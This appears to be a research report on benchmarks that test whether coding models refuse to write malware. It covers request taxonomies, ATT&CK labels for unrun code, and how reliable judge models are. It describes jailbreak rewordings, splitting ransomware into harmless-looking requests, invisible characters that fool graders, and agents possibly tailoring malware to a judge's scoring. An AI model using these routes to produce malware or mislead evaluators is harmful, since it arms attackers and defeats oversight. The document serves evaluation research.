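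MalwareBench sorts requests by the malicious intent of the person asking. In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) divided them into six domains: download and propagation, privilege access, information theft, system destruction, resource abuse, and denial of service. They split these further only where they saw a need. Denial of service, which means flooding a system until it stops responding, has only two subcategories, attacks from one source and attacks from many. They divided information theft one level further, down to programs that track how someone uses their hardware.

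This gave 29 subcategories. Specialists wrote 320 requests for them by hand, some general and some detailed, across five operating systems. The often-quoted total of 3,520 comes from rewording each request in eleven ways intended to weaken refusals, so it overstates the variety of programs. Each subcategory has about eleven original requests, so one changed answer moves its refusal rate by about nine percentage points.

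*CySecBench* is far larger, with 12,662 requests, because language models wrote them. Wahréus, Hussain and Papadimitratos (2025) had one model list 657 attack-related terms and sorted them into ten groups. A second model turned the terms into questions and instructions. Other models then filtered out harmless requests and rephrased unclear ones. The groups range in size from 741 requests (Evasion Techniques) to 2,130 (Network Attacks).

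The groups overlap a good deal. Cloud, Control System, Hardware, Internet of Things, Network and Web Attacks are named after the target, whereas Malware and Cryptographic Attacks are named after the means or the weak point. Intrusion Techniques includes SQL injection, an attack on web applications, although Web Attacks is a separate group. Rootkits appear under both Hardware and Control System Attacks. Wahréus and colleagues present the collection as a way to elicit malicious code, but all thirty sample requests they print are questions, and many call for an explanation.

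### One program in four schemes

Suppose someone asks for a Windows program that runs whenever the computer starts, records what the user types and sends it to a remote server. The table shows where this request fits most naturally in each scheme.

| Scheme | Category | What the category describes |
|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | Persistence, Collection and Exfiltration | The attacker's immediate goals, one for each part of the program |
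| RMCBench | Spyware | The type of program |
| MalwareBench | Information theft | The intent of the person asking |
| CySecBench | Malware Attacks | The means of attack |

The last three schemes each give the program one label, but the labels describe different properties of it. A model's refusal rates for "spyware" and "information theft" could differ simply because the second category also includes programs that copy documents.

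The program uses at least three ATT&CK techniques. It starts with the computer (Boot or Logon Autostart Execution), records the keyboard (Input Capture, with Keylogging as the sub-technique), and sends out the record (one of the Exfiltration techniques, depending on the connection it uses). ATT&CK lists Keylogging itself under two tactics, Collection and Credential Access. Two careful evaluators who each had to pick one label could therefore choose differently.

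Whether requests are sorted by technique or by type of malware also affects what counts as success. If a model writes spyware that records keystrokes well but fails to start with the computer, a test organised by technique can credit two of the three parts, while a test organised by type of malware has to pass or fail the whole program. However, a model that supplies all three parts in answer to separate requests succeeds in three technique categories without having shown that it can join the parts together.

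The encryption program clearly belongs under Ransomware in RMCBench and Malware Attacks in CySecBench. CyberSecEval's original categories have no obvious place for it, and none of MalwareBench's six domains is named after extortion. System destruction is probably the closest, but it is an imperfect fit because an attacker who wants to be paid needs the victim to believe that the files can be restored.

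### A review of thirteen collections

Young and Moody compared these four collections and nine others in their systematic review of May 2026. They looked for public sets of requests that test whether coding models refuse to write malicious programs. They found roughly 370 items, about 150 of them distinct, by searching databases and the reference lists of papers they had already found. Each of them independently screened the titles and abstracts, which left thirty candidates, and they kept thirteen. They added one of the thirteen, ASTRA, after its lead author emailed them.

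They recorded the same details for every collection, such as its size, its categories and how its makers labelled the answers, but did not rerun any tests. They were slightly inconsistent about which collections to include. They excluded AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for agents, because only about ten of its requests concerned cybercrime, but kept JailbreakBench, which also has about ten relevant requests. This hardly affects the comparison of large collections, but it makes the count of thirteen less meaningful.

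None of the thirteen collections reported Fleiss' kappa or a similar agreement statistic for their refusal labels, which record whether an answer counts as a refusal. Some makers labelled the material themselves, others relied on a judge model or on what happened when code ran, and others used the origin of the code as the label. Readers can't tell how many answers were hard to classify, but some probably were, because an answer can comply with only part of a request.

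Young and Moody go too far, however, when they name the absence of human baselines for checking judge models as a gap across the whole literature. The makers of three of the collections compared their judges with people:

- Bhatt and colleagues inspected the 465 answers already mentioned.
- Li and colleagues had three specialists label 300 answers. The best judge model, GPT-4o, matched them on whether the model had refused in about 90 per cent of cases, but gave exactly the same labels for both refusal and quality in only 68 per cent.
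- Chen and colleagues checked 269 labels from ChatGPT-4 and report an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. Their own table shows 237 matches, which is 88.1 per cent.

The higher figure in the last case comes from weighting the accuracy for each label by how often ChatGPT-4 used that label, instead of how often the human checkers used it. Most of the errors concerned unclear answers. ChatGPT-4 found all 60 real refusals and wrongly labelled five other answers as refusals, so the effect on refusal rates is small. But none of the three papers reports how often the human checkers agreed with one another, which kappa would measure.

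The review ends with six recommendations, and Young and Moody cite their own prompt bank as an example for three of them. They disclose that they made the bank, which isn't one of the thirteen collections. One of the three recommendations is to report kappa alongside every refusal rate. But the bank's kappa measures agreement on how requests were labelled, so a team that copied the method would still have no agreement figure for its refusal labels.

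### The merged list of 22 categories

To compare coverage, Young and Moody merged the lists from all thirteen collections into a single list of 22 categories. They combined near-synonyms, so remote-access tools, backdoors and Trojans share a category, and keystroke recorders count as spyware. They then estimated how many requests each collection had in each category.

Six categories appear in seven or more collections:

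- Trojans, remote-access tools and backdoors
- information theft and exfiltration
- network attacks
- spyware and keystroke recorders
- ransomware and cryptominers (programs that use a victim's computer to generate digital currency)
- phishing and theft of login details

Denial of service and attacks on web applications are also well represented. Young and Moody attribute the concentration to convenience: public reports describe these attacks well, existing catalogues list them, and a short request can express them.

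Several categories are thinly covered. Firmware exploits, which attack the software built into a device, have about 50 requests, all from ASTRA. Requests for attacks on connected devices and on hardware, including side-channel attacks that infer secrets from signs such as timing, come almost entirely from CySecBench. Supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software before it reaches its users, appear in only two collections, RedCode and ASTRA. Persistence after a break-in appears in five collections but makes up a small share of each.

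A subject marked "thin" here is often one that few teams have covered, even if it has many requests. CySecBench alone has 1,099 requests about connected devices, more than twice as many as RMCBench has in total. The firmware figure is also misleading, because CySecBench lists firmware downgrades and attacks on the firmware of connected devices under other headings. Young and Moody worked from each collection's published categories and did not relabel individual requests. Where a collection gave no breakdown, they assumed that its requests were spread evenly. They rightly call the result a qualitative map, and its individual numbers shouldn't carry much weight.

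Some collections also reuse requests from others, so appearing in many collections doesn't prove independent coverage. JAWS-Bench, a later test for coding agents, includes 182 requests from RMCBench, and JailbreakBench includes some from AdvBench, another of the thirteen.

Young and Moody offer the 22 categories as a possible standard. A shared list would make gaps easier to see, but this one mixes attack techniques with types of malware, as its sources do. The keystroke recorder could go under spyware, information theft, theft of login details or persistence. Ransomware and cryptominers share a category although one locks the victim's files and the other uses up processing power, so a combined score could hide a large difference in what a model can write.

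### Gaps that more requests cannot fill

Some gaps exist because nobody has written the requests. Young and Moody call a category with this kind of gap under-represented, and a team can fill it by writing more requests. Other categories don't suit a test in which the model receives one request and returns code, which Young and Moody call non-applicability. Extra requests won't help there because the evaluator needs a different kind of test.

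Young and Moody's clearest example is firmware. To exploit a flaw in it, an attacker normally needs a copy of the firmware and equipment to observe how it behaves. A side-channel attack may depend on the internal state of a particular processor, which can't be determined from the source code. For subjects like these, they suggest multi-step tests such as the autonomous attack in CyberSecEval 3. An agent on a Windows virtual machine would still lack the device or processor, so the evaluator would have to supply those too.

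They don't always apply the distinction consistently. They list firmware and side-channel attacks among the under-represented categories, for which they recommend new collections, and also among those that single requests may be unable to test. Both descriptions can be right if the first refers to a score for willingness and the second to a score for ability. CySecBench shows that it is possible to write a request about firmware, and a single request is enough to measure whether a model is willing to answer. But more requests of the same kind wouldn't show whether the model is able to give an answer that works on a real device.

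## Which attack categories apply to code that has not been run

A request for a firmware exploit can have a category whether or not anyone owns the device, because the category describes what the person wants. The code that comes back is harder to label. ATT&CK's techniques describe things that attackers do, and a file that nobody has run hasn't done anything. The case against giving such a file a technique label has four steps:

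1. A technique is a way in which an adversary acts to reach a goal.
2. Code that nobody has run has not acted, and it has no target.
3. A technique label on such code therefore doesn't record a use of the technique.
4. A sum of such labels therefore doesn't measure attack capability.

The argument's conclusion goes too far. Its first three steps are roughly right, but the fourth follows only if the labels leave out some information that an evaluator could have supplied. Suppose graders read 40 programs and gave each a different technique label, and the developer then reported that its model "covers 40 ATT&CK techniques". The argument implies that readers can learn nothing from this figure about what the model could do for an attacker.

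### Programs can have techniques too

ATT&CK lists techniques for software as well as for attackers, and Strom and colleagues describe a program as "an instantiation of a technique". Under their rules, analysts should list on a hacking group's page only the techniques that its members seem to have carried out themselves. Whatever a program did without the members' intervention goes on the program's own page. MITRE counts 842 pieces of software in the Enterprise part of ATT&CK version 20.

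Those programs need not be malicious. ATT&CK's "tool" category includes PsExec, which administrators use to run commands on other computers, and several utilities that come with Windows. MITRE lists them because attackers also use them. A technique on PsExec's page means the program can be used for that technique, even though many people run it for legitimate work.

The precedent is limited because a newly generated program has no history of use that analysts could compare with its labels. The argument's first step still needs a small correction, because a technique is a way of acting that either a person or a program can carry out, although code that nobody has run has not carried one out.

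### Writing malware is itself a technique

ATT&CK has a category for writing malware, which applies even if nobody has run the code. The sub-technique Develop Capabilities: Malware (T1587.001) belongs to the tactic Resource Development, which covers the preparations attackers make for an operation. According to MITRE's *Develop Capabilities* (2020), it includes building backdoors, tools for use after a break-in and infected removable media. MITRE lists its platform as "PRE" and warns that much of the activity takes place where the target cannot see it. A gang that finishes a ransomware program on its own computers has carried out this sub-technique, even if the police arrest its members before they use the program.

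The entry's examples fit this reading. The group behind the Triton attack on industrial safety equipment developed its malware before the attack. Development can also continue during an operation. Attackers in Poland in 2025 changed their program after the victims' security software detected it, then tried the new version the same day. Another group, which MITRE calls NIMBUS MANTICORE, has used AI-generated code in its malware.

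Ransomware requested from a language model can be hard to classify in ATT&CK, which has separate sub-techniques for developing malware and acquiring it. MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020) covers malware that attackers download, buy or steal. Under ATT&CK's rule for contractors, a contractor's work may count as the attackers' own development if the attackers help to shape the requirements and keep the result more or less to themselves. Someone who instructs a model meets the first condition but may not meet the second, because the model may write much the same program for the next person who asks.

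MITRE seems to favour classifying code that has not been run as development. The parent entry, *Develop Capabilities*, mentions that attackers may use AI for this work. Version 19 of ATT&CK added techniques for producing text, audio and video, such as fake job advertisements. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* shows that these techniques exclude malicious code and scripts, and that their entries refer readers to *Develop Capabilities* for those.

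T1587.001 is therefore the category that applies to a finished malicious program that has not been run. But it is a doubtful label for a test result, because the entry concerns adversaries and an evaluator doesn't plan to attack anyone. Strictly, the test shows that the model could do this part of the work for an attacker.

The label also doesn't distinguish ransomware from a worm or a keystroke recorder. An evaluator who used no other label would report the same single category, out of 706, for all three. To tell the programs apart, the evaluator needs labels for what they would do when run.

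Code that has not been run can still have an identifiable target. *Inside the Matrix* (Oosthoek and Doerr, 2021) analyzes BBSwift, a program from the 2016 theft at Bangladesh's central bank. The program contained database queries for the software that banks use to send payment messages over the SWIFT network. It watched for log entries showing that the bank's staff had signed in, and it could forge the printed confirmations they used to check payments. A reader could tell from the file what kind of system it was meant for, and very nearly which one.

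Details of a target in a program's code help a reader judge under what conditions the program would work, but including them is not the same as attacking the target.

### A label as a conditional claim

A file that has not been run is not enough evidence to infer an attack. Strom and colleagues expect analysts to be cautious even when inferring details from real traffic. An analyst who reads in an incident report that malware contacted its server over HTTP, the protocol of the web, shouldn't assume that it used port 80, the usual port, because attackers sometimes choose others.

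To get from there to the claim about capability, the argument needs another premise, namely that only past uses can show what something is capable of. People don't normally reason like this. A lifeboat that has never left its ship may be able to hold sixty people, and an inspector can check. Claims about capability are conditional from the start, and so was the label suggested earlier for the encryption program. In general form, it reads:

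if someone runs artefact a in environment E, then a carries out technique T.

The environment (E) includes the operating system, the versions of other software, the permissions the program starts with, and any network or target it needs. The design document gives each ATT&CK technique fields for platforms, system requirements, and the lowest permissions needed, so an evaluator doesn't have to invent a format for E.

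Without E, the label could mean either of two things:

- There is some environment in which a carries out T. Almost any plausible program passes, because an evaluator can imagine a machine that suits it.
- The artefact a carries out T in every environment. Almost no program passes, because a Windows program fails on an ordinary Linux machine.

Neither is very useful as a measure. The evaluator therefore has to choose E before looking at the answers and then test the program, because the label is a prediction until someone has checked that the program does what the label describes.

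A claim about the model needs a further set of conditions, C, which covers how the evaluator asked, how many attempts the model had and whether it worked with a scaffold. The quantity of interest is then a success rate:

success rate for T = attempts whose artefact carries out T in E / all attempts made under C

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at a program that starts itself again whenever Windows restarts. Graders read the results and label 12 of them as Persistence, but only 5 work on the chosen version of Windows. The success rate is 5/20, or 25 per cent, whereas the labels alone would have suggested 60 per cent. (The evaluator should report any refusals separately.)

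Once the evaluator has stated E and tested the programs, the sum of the labels measures how many techniques the model can write working code for, though not whether it could carry out a whole operation. Without those tests, the sum measures what the graders believed about the code.

### How malware analysts label programs they have not run

Malware analysts face a similar problem every day. They receive suspicious files and need to know what each one could do, often before anyone has run it. Many use capa, a free tool from the security company Mandiant. Ballenthin and Raabe (2020), in *capa*, explain how it works:

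1. The tool extracts features from the file. Some are visible in the raw data, such as pieces of text and the names of Windows functions that the program uses. Others appear only after the tool has translated the machine code into readable instructions.
2. It compares the features with a set of rules. Each rule describes a capability as a combination of features, which may have to occur close together. The rule for opening one common type of network connection requires three particular numbers and a call to either of two Windows functions, all within one short block of instructions.
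3. If the file contains the whole combination, capa reports the capability and can show where in the file it found each feature.

Reverse engineers, who work out what a program does from its machine code, write the rules. Mandiant's project page, *Extract capabilities from executable files*, reports more than 890 rules, with references to ATT&CK and the Malware Behavior Catalog. A rule's author can attach example files that contain the capability, so the project can automatically check that the rule still finds them.

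Reading a file can reveal things that running it would not. Ballenthin and Raabe demonstrate this with a practice sample from a malware textbook. The program connects to a server and waits for one of two commands, either to pause or to start another program. In a sandbox without an internet connection, the server never answers, so neither command arrives. The code for handling the commands is still in the file, and Ballenthin and Raabe describe the program as having the capability even though not every part executes on each run. They conclude from this combination of capabilities that the program is a backdoor.

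capa's labels are close to the conditional claim but weaker. A match means that the file contains features that usually accompany a behaviour. It doesn't establish that the program ever reaches that code, that the code works on a given machine, or what the author intended. The project's description, Mandiant's *capa*, is similarly cautious, presenting the output as what the tool "thinks the program can do".

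Such labels also deserve less trust when applied to generated code. Files that analysts receive from real attacks mostly work, since someone chose to use them, so the right features are good evidence of the behaviour. Code generated by a model may contain the right function names in the right order and still have a mistake that stops it almost as soon as it runs.

Models often write in Python, which capa cannot read. It reads compiled Windows and Linux programs and short pieces of machine code. An evaluator could compile answers written in a language such as C and then run capa on them. The first step would also remove any answer that fails to compile.

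Elhamer, Ballenthin and colleagues (2024) extended capa so that it can also find capabilities in reports from a sandbox called CAPE, partly to help analyze programs whose code is compressed or disguised. Two identical capa labels can therefore rest on different evidence, either features in a file or a record of what the program did. A results table that uses capa's labels should note which kind of evidence is behind each one.

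The Malware Behavior Catalog provides a vocabulary for such labels. According to its documentation, *mbc-markdown*, its objectives are based on ATT&CK's tactics, with two more for ways malware resists analysis. Besides larger behaviours, the catalogue includes micro-behaviours, which are small actions, such as creating a folder, that harmless programs also perform.

Oosthoek and Doerr argue that the Malware Behavior Catalog suits a lone file better than ATT&CK, which they would keep for cases where investigators have evidence of the whole intrusion. They identified 24 capabilities in BBSwift by reading its machine code, then looked for a label for each in both catalogues. According to their table, 6 had a label in ATT&CK, 15 had one in the Malware Behavior Catalog, and 7 had none in either.

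Of the 15 capabilities that the Malware Behavior Catalog labelled, 10 had only a micro-behaviour, such as copying a file. Without those, it labelled 5, one fewer than ATT&CK. Oosthoek and Doerr recognise that micro-behaviours may add noise. They also studied only one program, which they chose partly because its authors had not disguised the code. Both catalogues have changed since 2021. These limits matter less for their more general point that even a skilled reader can't tell from the file how the program reached the bank's computers or how it first started. ATT&CK has whole tactics for these steps.

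They also complain that MITRE gave analysts no guidance on when not to apply a technique, so different people label the same program differently. Their own paper shows how easily this happens, since it lists Execution Guardrails (making a program run only under conditions its author has chosen) under Execution in a table and under Defense Evasion in a diagram.

### Sorting the fifteen tactics

An evaluator can tell more from unrun code for some tactics than for others. The table sorts all 15 Enterprise tactics by what else the evaluator needs to know before a label is justified. This grouping is original to this report, not MITRE's, and "doubtful" marks the placements most open to dispute. "Hiding from defences" and "impairing defences" describe the two tactics that replaced Defense Evasion.

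| What the label needs | Tactic | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writing alone | Resource Development (doubtful in tests) | A finished ransomware program | Building the program is the technique, though an evaluator is not an adversary |
| The code and its platform | Execution | A program that passes commands to the Windows command line | The code shows what it would start |
| | Persistence | A program that registers itself as a Windows service | Windows provides this function on every machine |
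| | Credential Access (doubtful) | A program that reads login secrets from memory | The steps are visible, but other techniques, such as guessing passwords, depend on the target's accounts |
| | Collection (doubtful) | A program that saves a picture of the screen every minute | The code shows what it records, but not whether the user agreed |
| | Command and Control (doubtful) | A program that asks a web server for instructions and follows them | The exchange is visible, but remote-support software works the same way |
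| A particular target | Reconnaissance | A script that scans one company's internet addresses | It gathers information about somebody, and the answers are not in the code |
| | Initial Access | An exploit for a flaw in a public web application | The target has to run the vulnerable version |
| | Privilege Escalation (doubtful) | A program that uses a Windows flaw to gain administrator rights | Success depends on updates and on the rights it starts with, though some methods use standard functions |
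| | Lateral Movement | A program that signs in to a second computer with a stolen password | It needs the second computer and a valid password |
| Intent or the defender | Discovery | A program that lists everything running on the computer | Administrators and ordinary software do this constantly |
| | Exfiltration | A program that copies documents to an outside server | An online backup does the same with permission |
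| | Impact | A program that encrypts documents | The owner may have wanted it |
| | Hiding from defences | A script that conceals its instructions in invisible characters | It stays hidden only if the defender's checks miss it |
| | Impairing defences | A program that switches off an antivirus product | The product has to be present and unable to resist |

In one sense every tactic depends on intent, because a tactic is an attacker's goal. The last group contains tactics whose code often has an innocent use or whose success depends on the defence. Since these are matters of degree, a strict evaluator could also move Collection, Credential Access and Command and Control into that group, leaving only Execution and Persistence as identifiable from the code and platform.

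A tactic's group also doesn't determine the group of every technique within it, because some techniques, like Keylogging, belong to more than one tactic. Scheduling a program to run later, an example from Strom and colleagues, can serve both Persistence and Privilege Escalation, which are in different groups here. Oosthoek and Doerr object that choosing one tactic forces the analyst to guess the attacker's motive, while listing all of them can mislead readers about what the program does. For unrun code, it is safer to label the technique and name a tactic only if the request or the code makes the aim clear.

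Even under the generous sorting, only 6 of the 15 tactics can be labelled from the code and its platform alone. An evaluator who reports results for all 15 without running any code is making assumptions about targets, intentions or defences for the other nine, and should state them.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's changelog describes invisible characters as a way to get past visual inspection and basic static analysis. They can also mislead graders, since a person or judge model that reads only the visible text could mark a malicious script as harmless. An automatic search before grading would find these characters.

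### Five hard cases

If a model writes a program that encrypts every document in a folder and sends the key to a server, but includes no ransom note, the program could be backup software or ransomware. A reviewer could check whether it can also decrypt the files, deletes other copies or hides its activity from the user, but even a program that does all three might only be carelessly designed.

The evaluator can record that the program encrypts files on a given platform if a test confirms it. The category Data Encrypted for Impact applies only if someone also uses the program on files without their owner's consent.

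Even a perfect reading of a remote administration script may not show whether it is part of an attack. An administrator might use a script that signs in to fifty computers with an administrator's account and runs the same command on each, but an attacker with a stolen password could run the same file. Strom and colleagues similarly note that people use valid accounts all the time, and that this use alone rarely justifies raising an alarm.

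The evaluator should mark the script as dual-use and can note that it would support Lateral Movement if an intruder ran it. ATT&CK treats PsExec similarly, listing the techniques it can be used for without classifying it as malware. Counting the script as a malicious program would be misleading, especially since PsExec already does much the same job.

An exploit can be correct and still fail because the target runs a different version of the software. If a model writes an exploit for version 4.1 of a web application and the test machine runs 4.2, in which the developers have fixed the flaw, the exploit does not carry out Exploit Public-Facing Application on that machine. It may still do so in an environment that runs 4.1.

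Recording only "failed" would omit the first result, and a label based only on reading the code would omit the second. Running the exploit against version 4.1 as well would show whether it works there. If the request specified the machine with version 4.2, however, the failure counts fully against the model on that task, because the task included finding a flaw that the machine has.

Sometimes the code calls a function that has a plausible name but that no library provides, and a grader with only moderate knowledge of the subject may not notice. The program would work on a machine where somebody had written the missing function, so unless the evaluator specifies the environment in advance, almost any broken program could pass.

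In a Python script, a call to a missing function usually causes an error only when the script reaches that line, so the code before it may still work. For example, a script might copy the user's documents into one folder and then fail when it tries to send them elsewhere. Running it could support the label Collection but not Exfiltration. The evaluator should also record how much work the repair takes, since a beginner might never find an error that a skilled attacker could fix in a minute.

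The last case is harmless code that forms part of a harmful program. Someone asks for a function that lists every document on a computer, then one that encrypts a file, then one that displays a message, and finally a short program that joins them. The first three have ordinary uses. Rules like capa's could recognise the encryption, but identifying the program as ransomware depends on the combination, just as Ballenthin and Raabe needed several features together before they called their sample a backdoor.

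Each code fragment should get only the label it would deserve by itself, plus a note of the request it came from. If ransomware is split into four fragments, giving each one the label of the whole would count the same program four times. Without the note, an evaluator would miss a user who obtained the whole program by asking for it in small steps. To find out whether the model supplied a working attack program, the evaluator has to assemble the fragments and run the result, making only changes that a person with the assumed level of skill could make.

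## Checking generated code, from reading it to running it

When a model writes a complete ransomware program, an evaluator can read it, compile it, search it for known features or run it on a machine full of dummy documents. These checks differ in evidence level, which is how strongly a result shows that code works. The levels range from a reader's judgement of the text to an effect on a defended system.

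| Evidence level | What a pass rules out | How bad code can still pass | How good code can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Judged from the text | Refusals, empty answers and code with an obviously different purpose | It reads well but calls a function that doesn't exist | The reader misunderstands an unusual method |
| 2. Parses or compiles | Grammatical mistakes, such as a missing bracket | It is valid code that does the wrong thing | It contains a blank for the user to fill in, or the evaluator has the wrong version of the language |
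| 3. Matched by static analysis | Code with none of the features that the tool looks for | The features are there, but the program never reaches them | It achieves the effect in a way that no rule describes |
| 4. Has the intended effect in a sandbox | Code that crashes or does nothing under the sandbox's conditions | The sandbox supplies rights or tools that a real target would not | It needs a particular target, or waits for something that never happens |
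| 5. Works in a realistic range | Code that works only on one specially prepared machine | The range is simpler than a real network | The range lacks the software that the code attacks |
| 6. Works against a defended system | Code that the defences in the test detect or block | The defences are out of date or badly configured | The test uses a product that few real targets have |

A program can fail one check and pass a later one. A static-analysis tool can find encryption functions in a file that doesn't compile, and a program with no recognisable features can still encrypt every document in the sandbox. Evaluators should therefore record the result of each check, not only the highest level a program reached.

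### From answers to working code

The rate at which a model produces working harmful code is the product of four rates:

P(working harmful code) = P(answers) × P(fits the request, given an answer) × P(runs, given fit) × P(has the intended effect, given it runs)

Each rate after the first applies only to the programs that passed the earlier steps. With invented figures and 1,000 requests, it works like this:

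| Step | Rate | Programs left |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers | 0.8 | 800 |
| The code fits the request | 0.7 | 560 |
| The code runs | 0.6 | 336 |
| The code has the intended effect | 0.5 | 168 |

The product is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.168, so a model that complies with 80 per cent of requests can produce working code for only 17 per cent of them. An evaluator who read the answers without running the code would report 80 per cent, or 56 per cent after checking whether the code fitted the request.

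Compliance rates can also rank models incorrectly. Suppose another model answers half the requests, but 90 per cent of its programs pass each later step. It produces working code for 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 36 per cent of requests, more than twice the first model's rate.

The 17 per cent applies to a single attempt. With five independent attempts at each request, the first model would produce at least one working program about 60 per cent of the time (1 − 0.832⁵). The real figure would probably be lower, because repeated attempts often share the same misinterpretation of the request. But an attacker who can repair small errors needs fewer attempts.

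### How often judge models are wrong

A judge model that only reads code can recognise sensible names, helpful comments and the right steps in the right order. But whether the program works may depend on things not shown in the code, such as the installed version of a library or the permissions on a folder. Even when an error is visible, finding it may require tracing values through many lines.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models miss errors when judging ordinary code. Eight models judged whether 1,405 Java functions and 1,281 Python functions matched their descriptions, and the researchers ran each function's tests to check the verdicts. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, but it accepted half of the incorrect functions.

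Judges also reject code that works. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a correct and a faulty program for each of more than 700 tasks. The models accepted some faulty programs and rejected some correct ones, and they rejected more correct ones when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a correction. Jin and Chen suggest that such prompts encourage models to look for faults that aren't there.

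The effect of a prompt on a model's judgement of code is hard to predict. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), GPT-4o recognised 52.4 per cent of the correct programs in one set of Python problems with a plain prompt and 85.4 per cent with a prompt that had it compare behaviour. On another set, a two-phase prompt lowered the rate from 63.7 to 48.3 per cent. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reviews earlier work on models that judge code and concludes that their decisions depend on the model, the task format and the prompt.

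If an evaluator knows how often a judge makes each kind of error, simple algebra can correct the score. Let w be the share of programs that work, s the share of working programs that the judge accepts, and f the share of broken programs that it accepts. Then:

share accepted = s × w + f × (1 − w)

w = (share accepted − f) / (s − f)

Suppose 30 per cent of a model's programs work and the judge accepts 80 per cent of working programs. If it also accepts half of the broken ones, as GPT-4-turbo did, it accepts 0.24 + 0.35 = 59 per cent of all programs, nearly twice the true share. The second formula recovers the 30 per cent, but only if the error rates are accurate. If f were really 0.4, the same 59 per cent would mean about 48 per cent of the programs worked.

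None of these measurements used malicious programs, so an evaluator can't assume the error rates carry over. Most functions in such benchmarks take an input and return an answer, whereas the effect of malware depends heavily on the machine it runs on. In a human check of a judge's verdicts on malware requests, *RedCodeAgent* (2025) found that most of the accepted programs were fairly complete, but that the judge had also accepted unfinished snippets and outlines. Evaluators still commonly judge malware from its text. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a judge model awards malware up to 10 points under a rubric that has to allow for placeholder functions that only print a message.

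A judge can agree with people much more often. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students in security agreed on all 50 reported vulnerabilities they checked, and the judge agreed with them on 48. But this judge had an easier task, since it compared each report with evidence about a known vulnerability, and agreement between readers does not show that code works.

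Judges can do better if they can run the code. The judge in *Breaking the Code* (2025) ran it, and in all 50 cases that the researchers checked, it was right about whether the program executed. However, a program that did nothing and ended without an error would also have counted as a success.

### Writing and running harmful code in RedCode

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has separate tests for writing harmful code and executing it. The writing test, RedCode-Gen, contains 160 requests for malware, 20 in each of eight categories. GPT-4 judged how completely each answer implemented the request, partly because malware is so open-ended that automatic tests of its behaviour are complicated to write. A compiler and VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, also checked the code.

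They tested each model alone and as an agent that could revise its code. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Setup | Accuracy according to the judge | Refused | Flagged by VirusTotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Alone | 69.4 | 19.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | Agent | 72.5 | 18.1 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeekCoder | Alone | 49.4 | 11.3 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeekCoder | Agent | 79.4 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Alone | 46.3 | 23.1 | 0.6 |
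| Mistral-7B | Agent | 75.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

Antivirus products rely heavily on features of malware they already know, so they can miss a new program that works and flag a faulty copy of an old one. The gap between 69.4 and 3.8 per cent for GPT-4o therefore doesn't mean that most of its programs were broken. Guo and colleagues take the low detection rates as a sign that generated malware is much less malicious than malware written by people, and the few detections as a sign that models may be able to write functional malware. Neither conclusion follows from a scan, because a scan doesn't show what the program would do.

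Some of the agents' improvement in score may come from fitting their code to the judge's criteria, since they could see the judge's score and comments before revising it. Mistral-7B's score rose by 29 percentage points, while the share of programs VirusTotal detected rose from about one in 160 to about two in 160.

RedCode-Exec covers execution, with 4,050 test cases in 25 scenarios. The agent receives risky code, or a plain-language description of it, and an instruction to run it in an isolated container. A script written for each case then checks the outcome and records a refusal, a failed execution or a success. If the instruction was to delete a file, for example, the script checks whether the file still exists.

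Before testing any agent, Guo and colleagues ran the risky code themselves to confirm that it worked with the files, websites and servers they had prepared, so later failures were unlikely to be caused by the environment. But success in RedCode-Exec doesn't always show that a model can write an attack, since many cases supply the code. Some scenarios involve ordinary programming mistakes, such as predictable random numbers.

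The two tests can give opposing results. Agents with stronger models, such as GPT-4, tended to refuse more of the risky code in RedCode-Exec but wrote more complete malware in RedCode-Gen. These models are now old and their scores are only of historical interest, but the contrast is a good reason not to average the two results.

### Comparing generated PowerShell code with the original

RedCode-Gen had no working program to compare each answer with. In *The Power of Words*, Liguori, Marescalco and colleagues (2024) used existing attack commands for this comparison. They collected 1,127 short PowerShell commands from tools for imitating attackers and from security websites, and paired each with an English description. They trained three small models on 80 per cent of the pairs and kept 10 per cent, about 113 commands, for the final test. They also tested ChatGPT 3.5 without this training.

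The researchers ran the generated and original commands on a Windows 10 virtual machine, resetting it after each one. A monitoring program recorded events such as file changes and network connections. They repeated the runs and discarded events that didn't recur. The comparison used three measures:

- Precision is the share of the generated command's events that the original also caused.
- Recall is the share of the original's events that the generated command also caused.
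- The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table compares the F1 score with two checks that don't run the code. Text similarity is a BLEU-4 score, which measures how many short sequences of words two texts share. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Parses | Text similarity | F1 for events |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 91.2 | 18.5 | 88.4 |
| CodeGPT | 98.2 | 21.7 | 88.4 |
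| CodeGen | 98.2 | 18.5 | 88.2 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 95.6 | 7.5 | 82.9 |

ChatGPT's commands looked very different from the originals but caused mostly the same events. Comparing the text would have underrated them, because PowerShell often allows several ways of writing the same instruction. Parsing can also mislead, since nearly 3 per cent of the original commands failed to parse. Liguori and colleagues explain that some of these contained blanks for the user to fill in.

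However, an F1 score of 88 per cent doesn't mean that 88 per cent of the commands worked. A command that failed at the crucial step could still share many events with the original, because the events in the paper's example include the loading of standard Windows libraries, which happens when PowerShell starts. The sample also provides little evidence about ransomware. Only 12 of the 1,127 commands belong to the tactic Impact, so the test set would contain about one.

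Two years later, the same group improved the method in *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues, 2026). They added 817 complete scripts of up to about 250 lines, most of them from real malware collections. They trained four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on 236 commands and scripts. To ignore routine activity, they compared alerts from 198 public detection rules, each describing a suspicious action.

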